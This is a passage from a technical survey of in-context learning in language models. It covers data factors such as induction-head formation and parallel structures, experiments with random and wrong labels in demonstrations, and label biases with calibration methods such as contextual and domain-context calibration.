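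In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) did find fading in real language models, but of a narrower ability, reasoning in context about unfamiliar tokens. They gave Pythia-1.4B, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are". When X was a token the model had never trained on, accuracy rose early in pre-training and then fell below chance. With ordinary letters, accuracy kept improving until it was almost perfect. The loss was reversible in GPT-2 large. After 2,000 steps of further training, in which a random 10% of tokens temporarily received random embeddings, accuracy on unseen tokens rose from 2% to 93%.

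Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, to memorise the home cities of eight people, then stated a different city in the prompt. The original model always repeated the city from the prompt. The fine-tuned model did so in four cases, gave the memorised city in two and produced a garbled name in the other two. This shows that a memorised fact can override a conflicting one in the prompt, but it is not evidence that the ability to learn from context generally declines over pre-training.

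*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) reproduced the rise and decline of in-context learning on Omniglot. Transformers that reused the same layers several times, or that started shallow and grew by duplicating layers, kept more of their in-context ability than an ordinary 12-layer transformer. An ordinary four-layer transformer kept about as much as the grown one, so starting shallow may matter more than growing. In language models of up to 3 billion parameters, both designs also gained more from context than the standard one. Those comparisons used finished models trained on the same amount of text, so they don't show whether the ability would have faded with longer training.

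## Do these findings hold for models trained on real data?

Several of these findings hold for models trained on real data, as far as researchers have been able to test. Patterns that helped small models learn from context also matter in ordinary text, and varied training tasks help a language model more than similar ones. The task diversity threshold is much harder to check, because nobody can count the tasks in web text. A page of film reviews, for example, might contain one task (writing reviews) or several (judging sentiment, naming directors, matching films to years), depending on how narrowly we define a task.

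Most of the small models also trained on sequences of demonstrations laid out like the test, which ordinary text rarely contains. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) treat learning from context in models trained this way as a distinct phenomenon from the same ability in models trained on ordinary data. They object that training on demonstrations can't explain why the ability appears in models that never had such training. We therefore need evidence from models whose training data wasn't already arranged as prompts.

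### When induction heads form in ordinary text

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models of 50 to 350 million weights on a billion tokens of English web text. They also examined saved versions of the public Pythia models with up to 7 billion weights. To detect induction heads, they showed each model a random sequence of tokens twice. For each token in the second copy, they measured how strongly each head attended to the token that came after it in the first copy.

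This score jumps early in training. The number of weight updates before the jump was close to

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

where *B* is the number of sequences in each update and *C* is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens of text. With 128 sequences, it gives only about 1,300 updates, but these use 170 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, although *B* and *C* enter into both counts, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

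The amount of repetition in the text affected the strength of the induction heads but had no significant effect on when they appeared. To find out how much repetition they need, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the word-pair statistics of real English and varied two properties. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, and reliability is how often the repeated token has the same successor as before. Across 60 models, the boundary for forming induction heads was roughly

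$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

If a tenth of the tokens are repeats, induction heads form only if the token that followed the earlier occurrence follows again about 37% of the time. If only a hundredth are repeats, it must follow again about 89% of the time. How reliably the same token follows matters more than how often tokens repeat. Induction heads formed when 10% of tokens were repeats and the same token followed 90% of the time, but not when 90% were repeats and the same token followed 10% of the time, even though both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs.

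These results support the small-model finding that burstiness favours learning from context, and they also indicate that the repetition has to be informative. The support for a Zipfian distribution is weaker. In fully artificial text, the distribution made a difference only close to the boundary, and only when the vocabulary also contained groups of tokens with similar successors.

The race between circuits that Gibson and colleagues described is still untested in language models. The formula predicts when one of these circuits, the induction head, will form, but Aoyama and colleagues did not measure how fast the models memorised their training text. They also measured attention and copying rather than few-shot accuracy, which Yin and Steinhardt found depends mostly on function-vector heads in larger models.

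### Removing parallel phrases from web text

In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed that parallel structures in ordinary text could serve as demonstrations. These are pairs of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template. In a medical article, for example, "mortality rates again in 2015" might come a few sentences before "Infant mortality in 2013". A model can use the first phrase to predict that the second will end with a year.

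To find such pairs automatically, they treated the earlier phrase as a training example for the later one. They took a small GPT-2 model, updated its weights once on the earlier phrase, and checked whether it now gave a higher probability to the last token of the later phrase:

$$\text{strength} = \log p(x_{\text{later}} \mid c_{\text{later}};\, w_{\text{after}}) - \log p(x_{\text{later}} \mid c_{\text{later}};\, w_{\text{before}})$$

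Here *x* is the phrase's last token, *c* is the text before it, and *w* stands for the weights. A separate update for every phrase would have taken too much compute, so the researchers updated on 128 phrases at a time. On 10,000 stretches of text, the resulting scores correlated at 0.71 with the exact ones.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token. They continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, on the altered text. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying the input, with 64 to 128 demonstrations. For comparison, they replaced the same number of tokens elsewhere.

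| Tokens replaced | Average fall in few-shot accuracy above chance |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 1.5% |
| Predictable from distant text, but not in parallel structures | 17.5% |
| In parallel structures, except repeated word pairs | 37.9% |
| In parallel structures of all kinds | 51.1% |

After fine-tuning on 128 examples, models trained on text without parallel structures could still do the tasks about as accurately as models trained on randomly damaged text (62.4% against 62.1% for the largest model). They had mainly lost the ability to work out the task from the prompt. This loss was smaller in larger models, falling from about 71% in the smallest to 38% in the largest, so it may be smaller still in current ones.

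The experiment by Chen and colleagues is good evidence that these models need parallel structures to keep their in-context ability. Random tokens in predictable places could also weaken that ability by training a model to rely less on its context, and the researchers used noise partly for this purpose, because skipping those tokens would have left the existing ability in place. But damaging other tokens that depend on distant text should also reduce that reliance, and it did much less harm. The experiment is weaker evidence about how the models first acquired the ability, since all four had finished their original pre-training.

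Exact repetition, which induction heads depend on, accounted for only part of the effect. When the researchers kept repeated word pairs but removed the other parallel structures, accuracy on the copying task still fell by 82%. Training on one kind of pattern therefore seems to help models learn others, much as mixing task families shortened the plateau in the experiments of Kim, Kwon and colleagues.

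Chen and colleagues also conclude that the diversity of parallel structures is crucial, since each type resembles a small task. The pairs they found ranged from punctuation patterns to basketball players and their positions. But they did not vary the number of types while holding the number of pairs fixed, so they did not test for a diversity threshold.

### Training on many labelled datasets

Researchers can count tasks if they train a language model on labelled datasets. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, did this with GPT-2 Large, a model with 770 million weights that was already old at the time. They collected 142 datasets for tasks such as question answering and sentiment classification. In each training step, the model read 16 demonstrations from one dataset and learned to predict the label of a seventeenth input. They then tested it on datasets that it had not trained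 on. (Symbol tuning, a later method, does something similar with unrelated labels.)

In the main comparison, with 61 training tasks and 26 test tasks, this raised the average few-shot score from 38.2 to 43.3. A model trained on the same 61 tasks but given no demonstrations in training or at test time scored 35.6. Most of the gain therefore came from practice with demonstrations, not just from seeing more tasks. The gain varied widely by task type. On natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the score rose from 34.0 to 49.0, although no training task was of that type. On paraphrase detection, it fell slightly, from 33.7 to 33.1.

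Min and colleagues also trained on random selections of 7, 15 and 30 tasks. Scores generally rose with the number of tasks, but selections of the same size gave quite different results. To test variety directly, they compared two sets of 13 tasks. The narrow set contained only sentiment analysis, topic classification and hate speech detection, and the model trained on it scored 38.8, hardly better than with no extra training. The model trained on the varied set scored 45.6, higher than the model trained on all 61 tasks. In another version of the method, where the model predicts the input from the label, training on all 61 tasks did better than training on the varied 13 (49.1 against 47.2).

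This result supports Goddard and colleagues' finding that the spread of the training tasks matters as well as their number, although it comes from one pair of task sets. We can learn little from it about the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, because GPT-2 had already been trained on web text. Even the model trained on 7 labelled tasks had therefore been exposed to an unknown number of others.

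### A curriculum with no natural data

Another way to avoid the counting problem is to generate all the training data, but from a far wider range of sources than linear regression. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two transformers together, a generator and a learner, both starting from random weights. The generator writes short programs, a simple virtual machine runs them, and the learner trains to predict the bytes they print. In principle, the programming language can express any computable pattern.

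The generator needs a reward for useful programs. Rewarding difficulty alone would favour programs that print random bytes, which are hard to predict but teach nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead used

$$r = \left|\, \nabla L(y) \cdot P\,(\theta_{\text{half}} - \theta_{\text{now}}) \,\right|$$

where *y* is the program's output and ∇*L*(*y*) is the gradient of the learner's loss on it, which determines how training on that output would change the weights. The bracket is the difference between the learner's weights halfway through the training so far and its weights now, and *P* adjusts for the step size of each weight. The reward is large when the output would move the weights along the line they have already been following. A program that the learner has mastered produces almost no gradient, and random bytes produce gradients with no consistent direction, so both earn little.

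The learner never trained on natural data, although the researchers used some text and DNA to choose training settings. They tested it with demonstrations of six tasks: reversing a string, following the operations on a stack (a list where the last item added is the first one removed), looking up a key's value, adding two numbers, and finding the largest or smallest of several. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations on all six tasks and came close to 100% on the first three. On the addition task, where results wrap around at 256, the learner first gave common bytes, then copied earlier ones. It began to get the last four binary digits right after about four demonstrations, and the first four after about eight.

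Two learners trained on fixed sources of artificial data did much worse. One, trained on random programs in the same language, showed little in-context learning. The other, trained on text from random grammars, did well at looking up values but poorly on the other five tasks.

The failure of random programs is a problem for any account based only on the number of possible tasks. Random sampling can produce any program that the generator could write, but useful programs are extremely rare. In 164 million random samples, Cowsik and colleagues found arithmetic sequences but no geometric, quadratic, cubic or Fibonacci-like ones. The trained generator had produced all of these by round 512, after about half a million new programs. This agrees with the earlier evidence that it matters which tasks are common in training.

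The reason self-play worked is less clear. The generator changed both the mix of programs and the order in which the learner saw them, and the in-context tests don't separate the effects of the two. The experiment covers a much wider range of tasks than regression does, but not at a much larger scale, since all the models had fewer than 25 million weights.

### Variety within a single table

Tabular models predict a missing column of a table from rows where that column is filled in, so the complete rows serve as demonstrations. Many train on synthetic tables and then work on real ones. In *TAFFY*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) used this setting to study whether varied data should share a context or appear in separate ones.

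They generated each table from a random causal model, a set of equations in which some columns influence others. They produced variants of it by sampling some kinds of row more often or changing a few of the equations. In half the training tasks, rows from two to four variants appeared together, without labels showing which variant each came from. In the comparison run, the model trained on the same kinds of variants, but each context held rows from only one.

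Li and colleagues tested both models on real classification datasets and ranked their accuracy against four existing models. The model trained on mixed contexts finished with the better average rank, and its lead grew during training. In a separate test, adding mixed contexts to the basic method modestly improved the average rank, from 2.40 to 2.17, where 1 is the best of five. However, ranks don't measure how much accuracy improved.

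The regression experiments could not have detected this effect, because each prompt contained a single task with inputs from one distribution. The result fits better with the Omniglot experiments, where the arrangement of examples within a sequence affected whether a model used them. It also suggests that the number of training tasks is not all that matters, since both models here trained on similar variants.

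### In-context learning from DNA

If learning from context depended on something specific to human language, a model trained only on DNA should not be able to do it. Breslow and colleagues compared Evo2, a family of models that predict the next nucleotide in a genome, with base models from the Qwen3 family, which are trained on text. The Evo2 models had 1, 7 and 40 billion weights. Both families had to infer rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every bit. Two randomly chosen nucleotides represented 0 and 1 for Evo2, and two randomly chosen digits did so for Qwen3.

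Averaged over 100 rules, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of demonstrations in both the Evo2 and Qwen3 families. With 128 demonstrations, the two larger Evo2 models exceeded 40% and the largest Qwen3 model reached about 35%. A baseline that always gives the most common output in the prompt did worse and did not improve with more demonstrations. This is evidence of task learning, since Evo2 is unlikely to have learned these rules from its DNA training data.

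On the rule that copies the input, Evo2 scored 62.5% and Qwen3 scored 12.5%, but the comparison does not show that Evo2 is better at learning from context. Qwen3 copies easily when the prompt uses arrows and line breaks, so the unfamiliar layout probably put it at a disadvantage, while long runs of a few symbols are normal for Evo2.

The result shows that learning from examples in the prompt does not require human language, but it is compatible with most of the small-model findings about data. Breslow and colleagues acknowledge that genomes also contain repeats and recurring motifs, which might have the same effect as parallel structures in text, but they did not alter Evo2's training data to test this. A direct test would follow Chen and colleagues' method by replacing the predictable parts of those motifs with random nucleotides, continuing the training, and checking whether accuracy still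 rises with the number of demonstrations.

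## Do the labels in the examples have to be correct?

Evo2 could infer the bit-string rules only from how the examples paired inputs with outputs, but a language model that can already classify film reviews may not need that pairing. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues tested this by replacing every label in the prompt with a random one from the task's label set, and found that performance fell only slightly.

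### Random labels and small losses

Min and colleagues used six language models, ranging in size from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. They ran each model with a direct method, which predicts the label from the input, and a channel method, which picks the label that makes the input most probable. They used 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt, but ran the two largest models on only six of these datasets.

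With random labels, scores fell by 0 to 5 points in nearly every case. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Some random labels are right by chance, so the researchers also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. With those prompts, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations in multiple choice. In classification its score dropped by nearly 10%, but it still did better than with no demonstrations.

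Some of these losses were small because the models had little accuracy to lose. With the direct method, three of the six models did not clearly beat guessing on many classification datasets, even with correct labels.

If the pairing contributes so little, what makes demonstrations useful? Min and colleagues removed each of their four candidate ingredients in turn.

| Ingredient | How they removed it | Effect on the score |
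|---|---|---|
| Mapping from inputs to labels | Random labels from the label set | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Kind of input | Random sentences from other text | 3 to 16 points lower in most settings |
| Set of labels | Random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points lower (direct), 0 to 2 (channel) |
| Format of input-label pairs | Inputs alone or labels alone | Close to no demonstrations, or worse |

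The label set matters less in the channel method because the model never has to produce a label, but the format matters in both methods. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) likewise reports that, in a detector for illicit online promotion, demonstrations without labels did worse than no demonstrations. Video models seem to rely less on complete pairs, since Hochlehnert and colleagues found that one example output without its input helped nearly as much as the full pair.

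Random labels did the least harm to MetaICL, the GPT-2 model trained on many labelled datasets, which lost at most 0.9 points. Min and colleagues suggest that this training encourages a model to use the simplest features of a prompt, such as its format, and to ignore the mapping from inputs to labels. Practice with demonstrations may therefore have partly taught MetaICL to follow a layout. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that demonstrations mainly helped four general-purpose models answer with the right words in the right form, and barely helped them tell the classes apart.

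### What the averages hide

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averaging over datasets conceals large differences between them. For each of 17 classification datasets, they varied the percentage of correct labels and fitted a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{percentage of correct labels}$$

They call the slope β<sub>1</sub> the sensitivity. Its average was 0.309, so going from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower the score by about 31 points. Random labels in a two-class task are right about half the time, so they would lower it by about 15 points, far more than the 2.6 Min and colleagues reported. The two figures come from different datasets, scoring rules and prompting methods. Yoo and colleagues found, for instance, that the channel method is less sensitive than the direct one.

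Sensitivity ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the value for a hate speech dataset. Where it was below 0.1, the models struggled to classify anything, which supports the suspicion that some of the apparent robustness to incorrect labels was due to poor performance.

The hate speech figure also calls for some caution, because wrong labels can change which label is most common in the prompt. Suppose nine posts in ten are harmless and a model always repeats the most common label in its prompt. With correct labels, it is right 90% of the time. If every label is wrong, "hateful" becomes the most common label and accuracy falls to 10%, even though the model never used the link between posts and labels. Yoo and colleagues checked for this effect by balancing the labels in the demonstrations for several uneven datasets. Sensitivity fell but remained substantial, at 0.189 for GPT-NeoX (20 billion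 weights) and 0.308 for GPT-J.

Their second measure is the share of the gain from demonstrations that depends on correct labels:

$$\text{label effect ratio} = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{random}}{\text{correct} - \text{none}}$$

Each term is the model's accuracy with that kind of demonstration. If a model scores 80 with correct labels, 74 with random labels and 50 with no demonstrations, the ratio is (80 − 74)/(80 − 50), or 0.2. The model therefore keeps four fifths of the gain from demonstrations when their labels are random.

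Both measures rose with the number of demonstrations and fell when the prompt described the task in more detail, because the model then had less to learn from the labels. Sensitivity also rose with model size up to about 6 billion weights, then levelled off.

### How a strong prior hides the loss

The film-review prompt shows why random labels can do so little damage. In its random version, two of the four labels are wrong, and the examples no longer give any evidence that praise goes with "positive". But the prompt still contains four film reviews, the words "positive" and "negative", and a layout that puts one of those words after each review.

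The prompt no longer contains any information about which label goes with which review, but a model that read millions of reviews in training already has that information in its prior. It can recognise the task from the rest of the prompt and still answer "positive" for "Never dull from start to finish".

Accuracy can also stay the same when the model's confidence changes. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.98 with correct labels and 0.80 with random ones. The random labels have lowered its confidence, but it answers "positive" either way and gets the same score.

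Now suppose the user wants reviews sorted by whether they mention the actors, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. "The cast is superb" gets an A and the other three get a B. The model has no prior reason to connect these letters with actors, so if the labels are random, it cannot tell what the user wants. A small drop in accuracy with random labels therefore shows that the model could do the task without the mapping, but not whether it could have learned the mapping if needed.

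### Recognition is flat and learning grows

Pan and colleagues tested both possibilities. They used random labels to measure task recognition and unrelated labels, such as numbers, to measure task learning. When they used unrelated labels, they also removed any wording that revealed the task. They ran models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on 16 classification datasets.

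Accuracy with random labels barely changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight randomly labeled demonstrations, beat guessing by about 10 points. Accuracy with unrelated labels started lower but rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations, and the largest models given 32 demonstrations did much better with unrelated labels than with random ones. With only 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well when the labels were numbers as when they were the correct natural labels. The largest LLaMA model improved in the same way but still did better with natural labels. Models improved more slowly on natural language inference than on sentiment, probably because the mapping from inputs to labels is harder to infer.

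This explains much of the earlier disagreement. Most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models of up to 13 billion weights and 16 demonstrations. In those conditions, models rely largely on recognition, so random labels reduce performance only slightly. With larger models and more demonstrations, the performance gap between correct and random labels widened. It is less clear why Yoo and colleagues saw sensitivity to labels level off at 6 billion weights, although Pan and colleagues' comparison across sizes used 32 demonstrations.

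The flat line for random labels could result from two effects that cancel out. Larger models may be better at recognizing the task, which would raise their scores. They may also learn more from the pairings of inputs and labels, which should lower their scores when the labels are random.

Unrelated labels don't perfectly isolate learning either, because a model could sort reviews by sentiment as usual and learn only that "foo" stands for "positive". *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) supports this kind of explanation. The models tested could learn tasks with altered answers but did much worse with altered inputs, and a chain of simple, familiar tasks could reproduce some of the new ones.

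### Do the two abilities compete during pre-training?

Wang and colleagues say that recognition and learning compete when, between two saved versions of a model, accuracy on one rises and accuracy on the other falls, each by more than one point. They measure the intensity of the competition by dividing the loss in one ability by the gain in the other. If recognition rises by 2 points while learning falls by 3, the intensity is 1.5.

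Models with more intense competition over all of pre-training tended to have lower few-shot accuracy at the end, with a correlation of −0.591. Within the Pythia family, competition was mostly less intense in larger models, though it began earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger network has enough neurons to use separate ones for each ability.

The evidence for actual competition is fairly weak. Two unrelated scores that fluctuate will move in opposite directions about half the time, so frequent opposite movements don't show that one ability grows at the other's expense. The correlation also comes from a small group of models that differ in their training data, and two of them don't fit the trend. In the two models the researchers followed most closely, few-shot accuracy usually rose during periods of competition.

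The two abilities usually peak at different times, so Wang and colleagues combined the predictions of the version of a model that was best at recognition and the version that was best at learning. Two small models combined this way could outperform a single model with more than twice as many weights.

### Separate attention heads

To find the largely separate heads for recognition and learning, Yang and colleagues scored each attention head's output, *a*, at the end of the prompt. Each label *y* has a direction *w*<sub>y</sub> in the hidden state that raises its score. With *y*\* as the correct label, the two head scores are

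$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Pa \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{average of } a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'}) \text{ over wrong labels } y'}{\lVert Pa \rVert}$$

where *Pa* is the part of the output that lies along the label directions. Suppose "positive" is the direction (1, 0), "negative" is (0, 1), and "positive" is correct. A head that outputs (3, 3) raises both words equally, so it scores 4.2 for recognition and 0 for learning. A head that outputs (1, −1) scores only 1.4 for recognition but also 1.4 for learning, because it favours the correct word over the wrong one.

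Yang and colleagues then disabled the top 3% of each kind of head in Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed with it. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30% but the share of valid labels fell by only about 10%, so the model still usually answered with a valid label but chose the wrong one much more often.

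The first result partly follows from the method, because the researchers had selected those heads for pushing the output towards the labels. In a more independent test, they scrambled the letters in the demonstrations' texts, which left the labels readable but no mapping to learn. Disabling the learning heads then made hardly any difference, while disabling the recognition heads was still very damaging. When they kept the texts and replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, the learning heads still mattered and the recognition heads mattered much less.

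The steering tests added a signal instead of removing one. Yang and colleagues recorded the outputs of the top heads on prompts with demonstrations, summed them, and added the result to the hidden state while the model processed a prompt without demonstrations. The signal from the recognition heads raised accuracy to about the level that demonstrations give, while the signal from the learning heads helped less. On these classification tasks, the model's main difficulty without demonstrations was apparently identifying which words to answer with.

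The ranking reversed when the model had to write a short film review with a given sentiment. Another language model graded the reviews, and those produced with the signal from the learning heads scored higher. This task has no fixed set of possible answers, so recognising a label set helps little.

### Retests on newer models

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, repeated Min and colleagues' design on seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. On tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, accuracy varied considerably with the share of correct labels. Adding demonstrations lowered accuracy when a quarter or fewer of the labels were correct. These models are much smaller than GPT-3, so size alone can't explain which models depend on the labels. All seven could learn consistently flipped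 labels to some extent.

The original result still holds in some cases. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) reports the same accuracy with true and random labels for DeepSeek-LLM-7B, about 0.895 on film reviews and 0.742 on customer reviews. Both are sentiment tasks, where a model probably has a strong prior.

Labels matter more when the prompt contains the examples most similar to the query, which is common in practice. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used such examples to classify political texts with Mistral and Llama models. On the two tasks where the examples helped most, taking the most common label among them, without using a language model, achieved 74 to 93% of the improvement. Most of the useful information was therefore in the labels. When the researchers kept the texts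 but swapped two of the labels, the models' answers shifted accordingly.

Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, measured how much wrong labels reduce accuracy in current commercial systems. Most of these were decision models, which rate how likely each answer on a fixed list is for a given text. Bodner gave them the examples most similar to the text being classified, drawn from a collection in which 30% of the labels were wrong. On Jev, the main model in the study, accuracy fell by 3.9 points when the wrong labels were random and by 7.0 when they were plausible alternatives. With plausible wrong labels, accuracy fell by an average of 12.6 points on six other decision models, and it also fell for a GPT-6 chat model on the one dataset tested.

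A wrong label both removes correct evidence and adds evidence for a wrong answer. To separate these effects, Bodner took 1,057 queries whose prompts each contained three correct examples, then either deleted examples or gave them different wrong labels. Deleting examples lowered performance by 13.1 points less than mislabeling them, so much of the harm came from the added wrong evidence. In another test, on queries that Jev usually got right, performance fell by 2.9 points when one of the three labels was wrong, 11.4 when two were and 38.2 when all three were. The prior and any remaining correct labels can make up for one wrong label much better than for three.

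Min and colleagues left tasks with open-ended answers for later work. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) provides some evidence from two models that process audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. Shuffling the labels among the recordings did not affect whether the models answered in the right format and barely changed how well they recognised a speaker's emotion, but it made their speech transcription noticeably worse. Emotions come from a short list that a model can recognise, whereas every recording needs its own transcript.

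Correct labels don't guarantee that demonstrations will help. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film reviews to reverse their sentiment and updated the labels to match. For example, they changed "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" to begin "I can't say" and labeled it "negative". They put up to 32 of these reviews in the prompts of models ranging from Llama 2 to Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then tested the models on ordinary reviews. Accuracy fell, sometimes below the level with no demonstrations, even though every label was correct and the prompt stated the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that many negated examples lead a model to treat ordinary reviews as if their sentiment were reversed too.

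## How do the choice and balance of labels bias the answer?

A prompt whose labels are all correct can still bias a model towards one of them. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights three positive film reviews followed by a negative one. The model then labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half were positive. Zhao and colleagues traced errors like this to the balance of the labels, their position in the prompt and the words used as labels.

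### Three biases in GPT-3

Majority label bias is a model's preference for answers that appear often in the prompt. A single demonstration's label is automatically the majority, so one demonstration can be worse than none. When Zhao and colleagues added one demonstration to the prompt for a task with 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 25.9%, mostly because the model kept repeating the demonstration's label. The bias also affects tasks without a fixed set of labels. On a fact-completion task with four demonstrations, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, when only 24.7% should have.

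Recency bias is a preference for answers near the end of the prompt. In the film-review example, it outweighed a three-to-one majority. On the fact-completion task, the model repeated the first demonstration's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the fourth demonstration's answer 16.1 points too often.

Common token bias is a model's tendency to answer with words that were frequent in its pre-training data. On the 14-topic task, where every topic was equally common, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The model tended to choose a topic more often if its name was more frequent on the web, with a correlation of 0.67.

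These biases take different forms in some later models. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested Llama 2 and Mistral models on 197 two-label tasks, varying the balance of labels among eight demonstrations. Imbalance made little difference until the rarer label appeared only once or not at all. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, found that the predictions of Qwen2.5 models tended to shift away from the latest label, an anti-recency bias.

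### Dividing out the bias

These biases often reduce a model's accuracy more than its ability to tell the classes apart. For one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, but still gave positive reviews higher probabilities than negative ones. Raising the cut-off for a positive answer from 0.5 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%.

Finding that cut-off directly would take labelled data. Zhao and colleagues instead estimated the bias by replacing the query with a content-free input such as "N/A", a method they call contextual calibration. Suppose the model's probability for a label *y* is proportional to a bias towards that label multiplied by the evidence for it in the query *x*:

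$$p(y \mid x, \text{prompt}) \propto \text{bias}(y) \times \text{evidence}(x, y)$$

If "N/A" contains no evidence for any label, the model's output for it is simply the bias. Dividing by that output therefore leaves only the evidence:

$$q(y) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x, \text{prompt})}{p(y \mid \text{N/A}, \text{prompt})}$$

As an invented example, suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for "N/A" and 0.6 for a real review.

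| Label | "N/A" | Review | Review divided by "N/A" | Rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| negative | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.61 |

The answer changes to "negative" because the model gave "positive" a lower probability with the review than without it. With two labels, the method amounts to moving the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to the probability the model gave that label on the content-free input, here 0.7.

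Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's outputs for "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder marker. With four demonstrations, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. With eight demonstrations, it raised the 2.7-billion-weight model's accuracy on film reviews from 54.0% to 82.0%. The largest model already scored 95.6% on the same reviews, and calibration left its accuracy almost unchanged at 95.3%.

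"Calibration" more often means making a model's confidence match its accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) trained a small transformer that uses the model's successes and failures on the demonstrations to estimate how far to trust an answer. With randomly chosen demonstrations, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy in Gemini 2.5 Flash from 12.2% to 4.5%.

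### Choosing a neutral input

Contextual calibration fails if the content-free input isn't neutral. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" pushed its answers on sentiment tasks towards "positive". This would happen if the model treated "N/A" as slightly negative, since dividing by its output for "N/A" would then overcorrect.

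Fei and colleagues also found a bias that comes from the subject matter of the inputs, which they call domain-label bias. Testing with "N/A" cannot detect it. When they gave GPT-J random words from a collection of tweets, it assigned a probability of 0.95 to "hate" and 0.05 to "neutral". Random English words had no such effect. A model that sorts medical notes into "sick" and "healthy" might have the same problem, because medical vocabulary is associated with illness regardless of what a particular note says.

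Their remedy, domain-context calibration, joins random words from the unlabelled inputs into strings of average input length and averages the model's label probabilities over 20 such strings. It then divides the model's probabilities for a real input by these averages and picks the label with the highest result. With the tweet figures above, a tweet to which the model assigns a 0.90 probability of "hate" gets 0.90/0.95 = 0.95 for "hate" and 0.10/0.05 = 2 for "neutral", so the calibrated answer is "neutral".

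On three tweet datasets with strong domain-label bias, GPT-J with eight demonstrations averaged 50.8 on a score that weights every class equally. Contextual calibration lowered the average to 48.4, while domain-context calibration raised it to 64.2. Neither larger GPT-3 models nor more demonstrations removed the bias.

Reif and Schwartz tested both methods on ten models and 279 tasks. Contextual calibration brought little or no gain and substantially increased the bias of instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration often helped, but mostly failed on instruction-tuned models with eight or more demonstrations. They suspect that placeholders and strings of random words are too unlike the inputs used in these models' instruction training.

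They therefore calibrated on the demonstrations. Their method removes one demonstration from the prompt, asks the model to label it using the others, and repeats this for each demonstration. It then averages the outputs separately for each correct label and combines those averages. Without that step, if six of eight reviews in the prompt were positive, a model that labelled them all correctly would look biased. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, this method was clearly more accurate and less biased than the other two, although considerable bias remained.

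### Label words that fail even when balanced

The words chosen as labels can matter more than their balance. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested 20 pairs of label words on five models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Two, Llama 3 and Qwen3.5, write from left to right. The other three are diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several passes. For ten of the pairs, the film reviews in the prompt stayed the same and only the label words changed.

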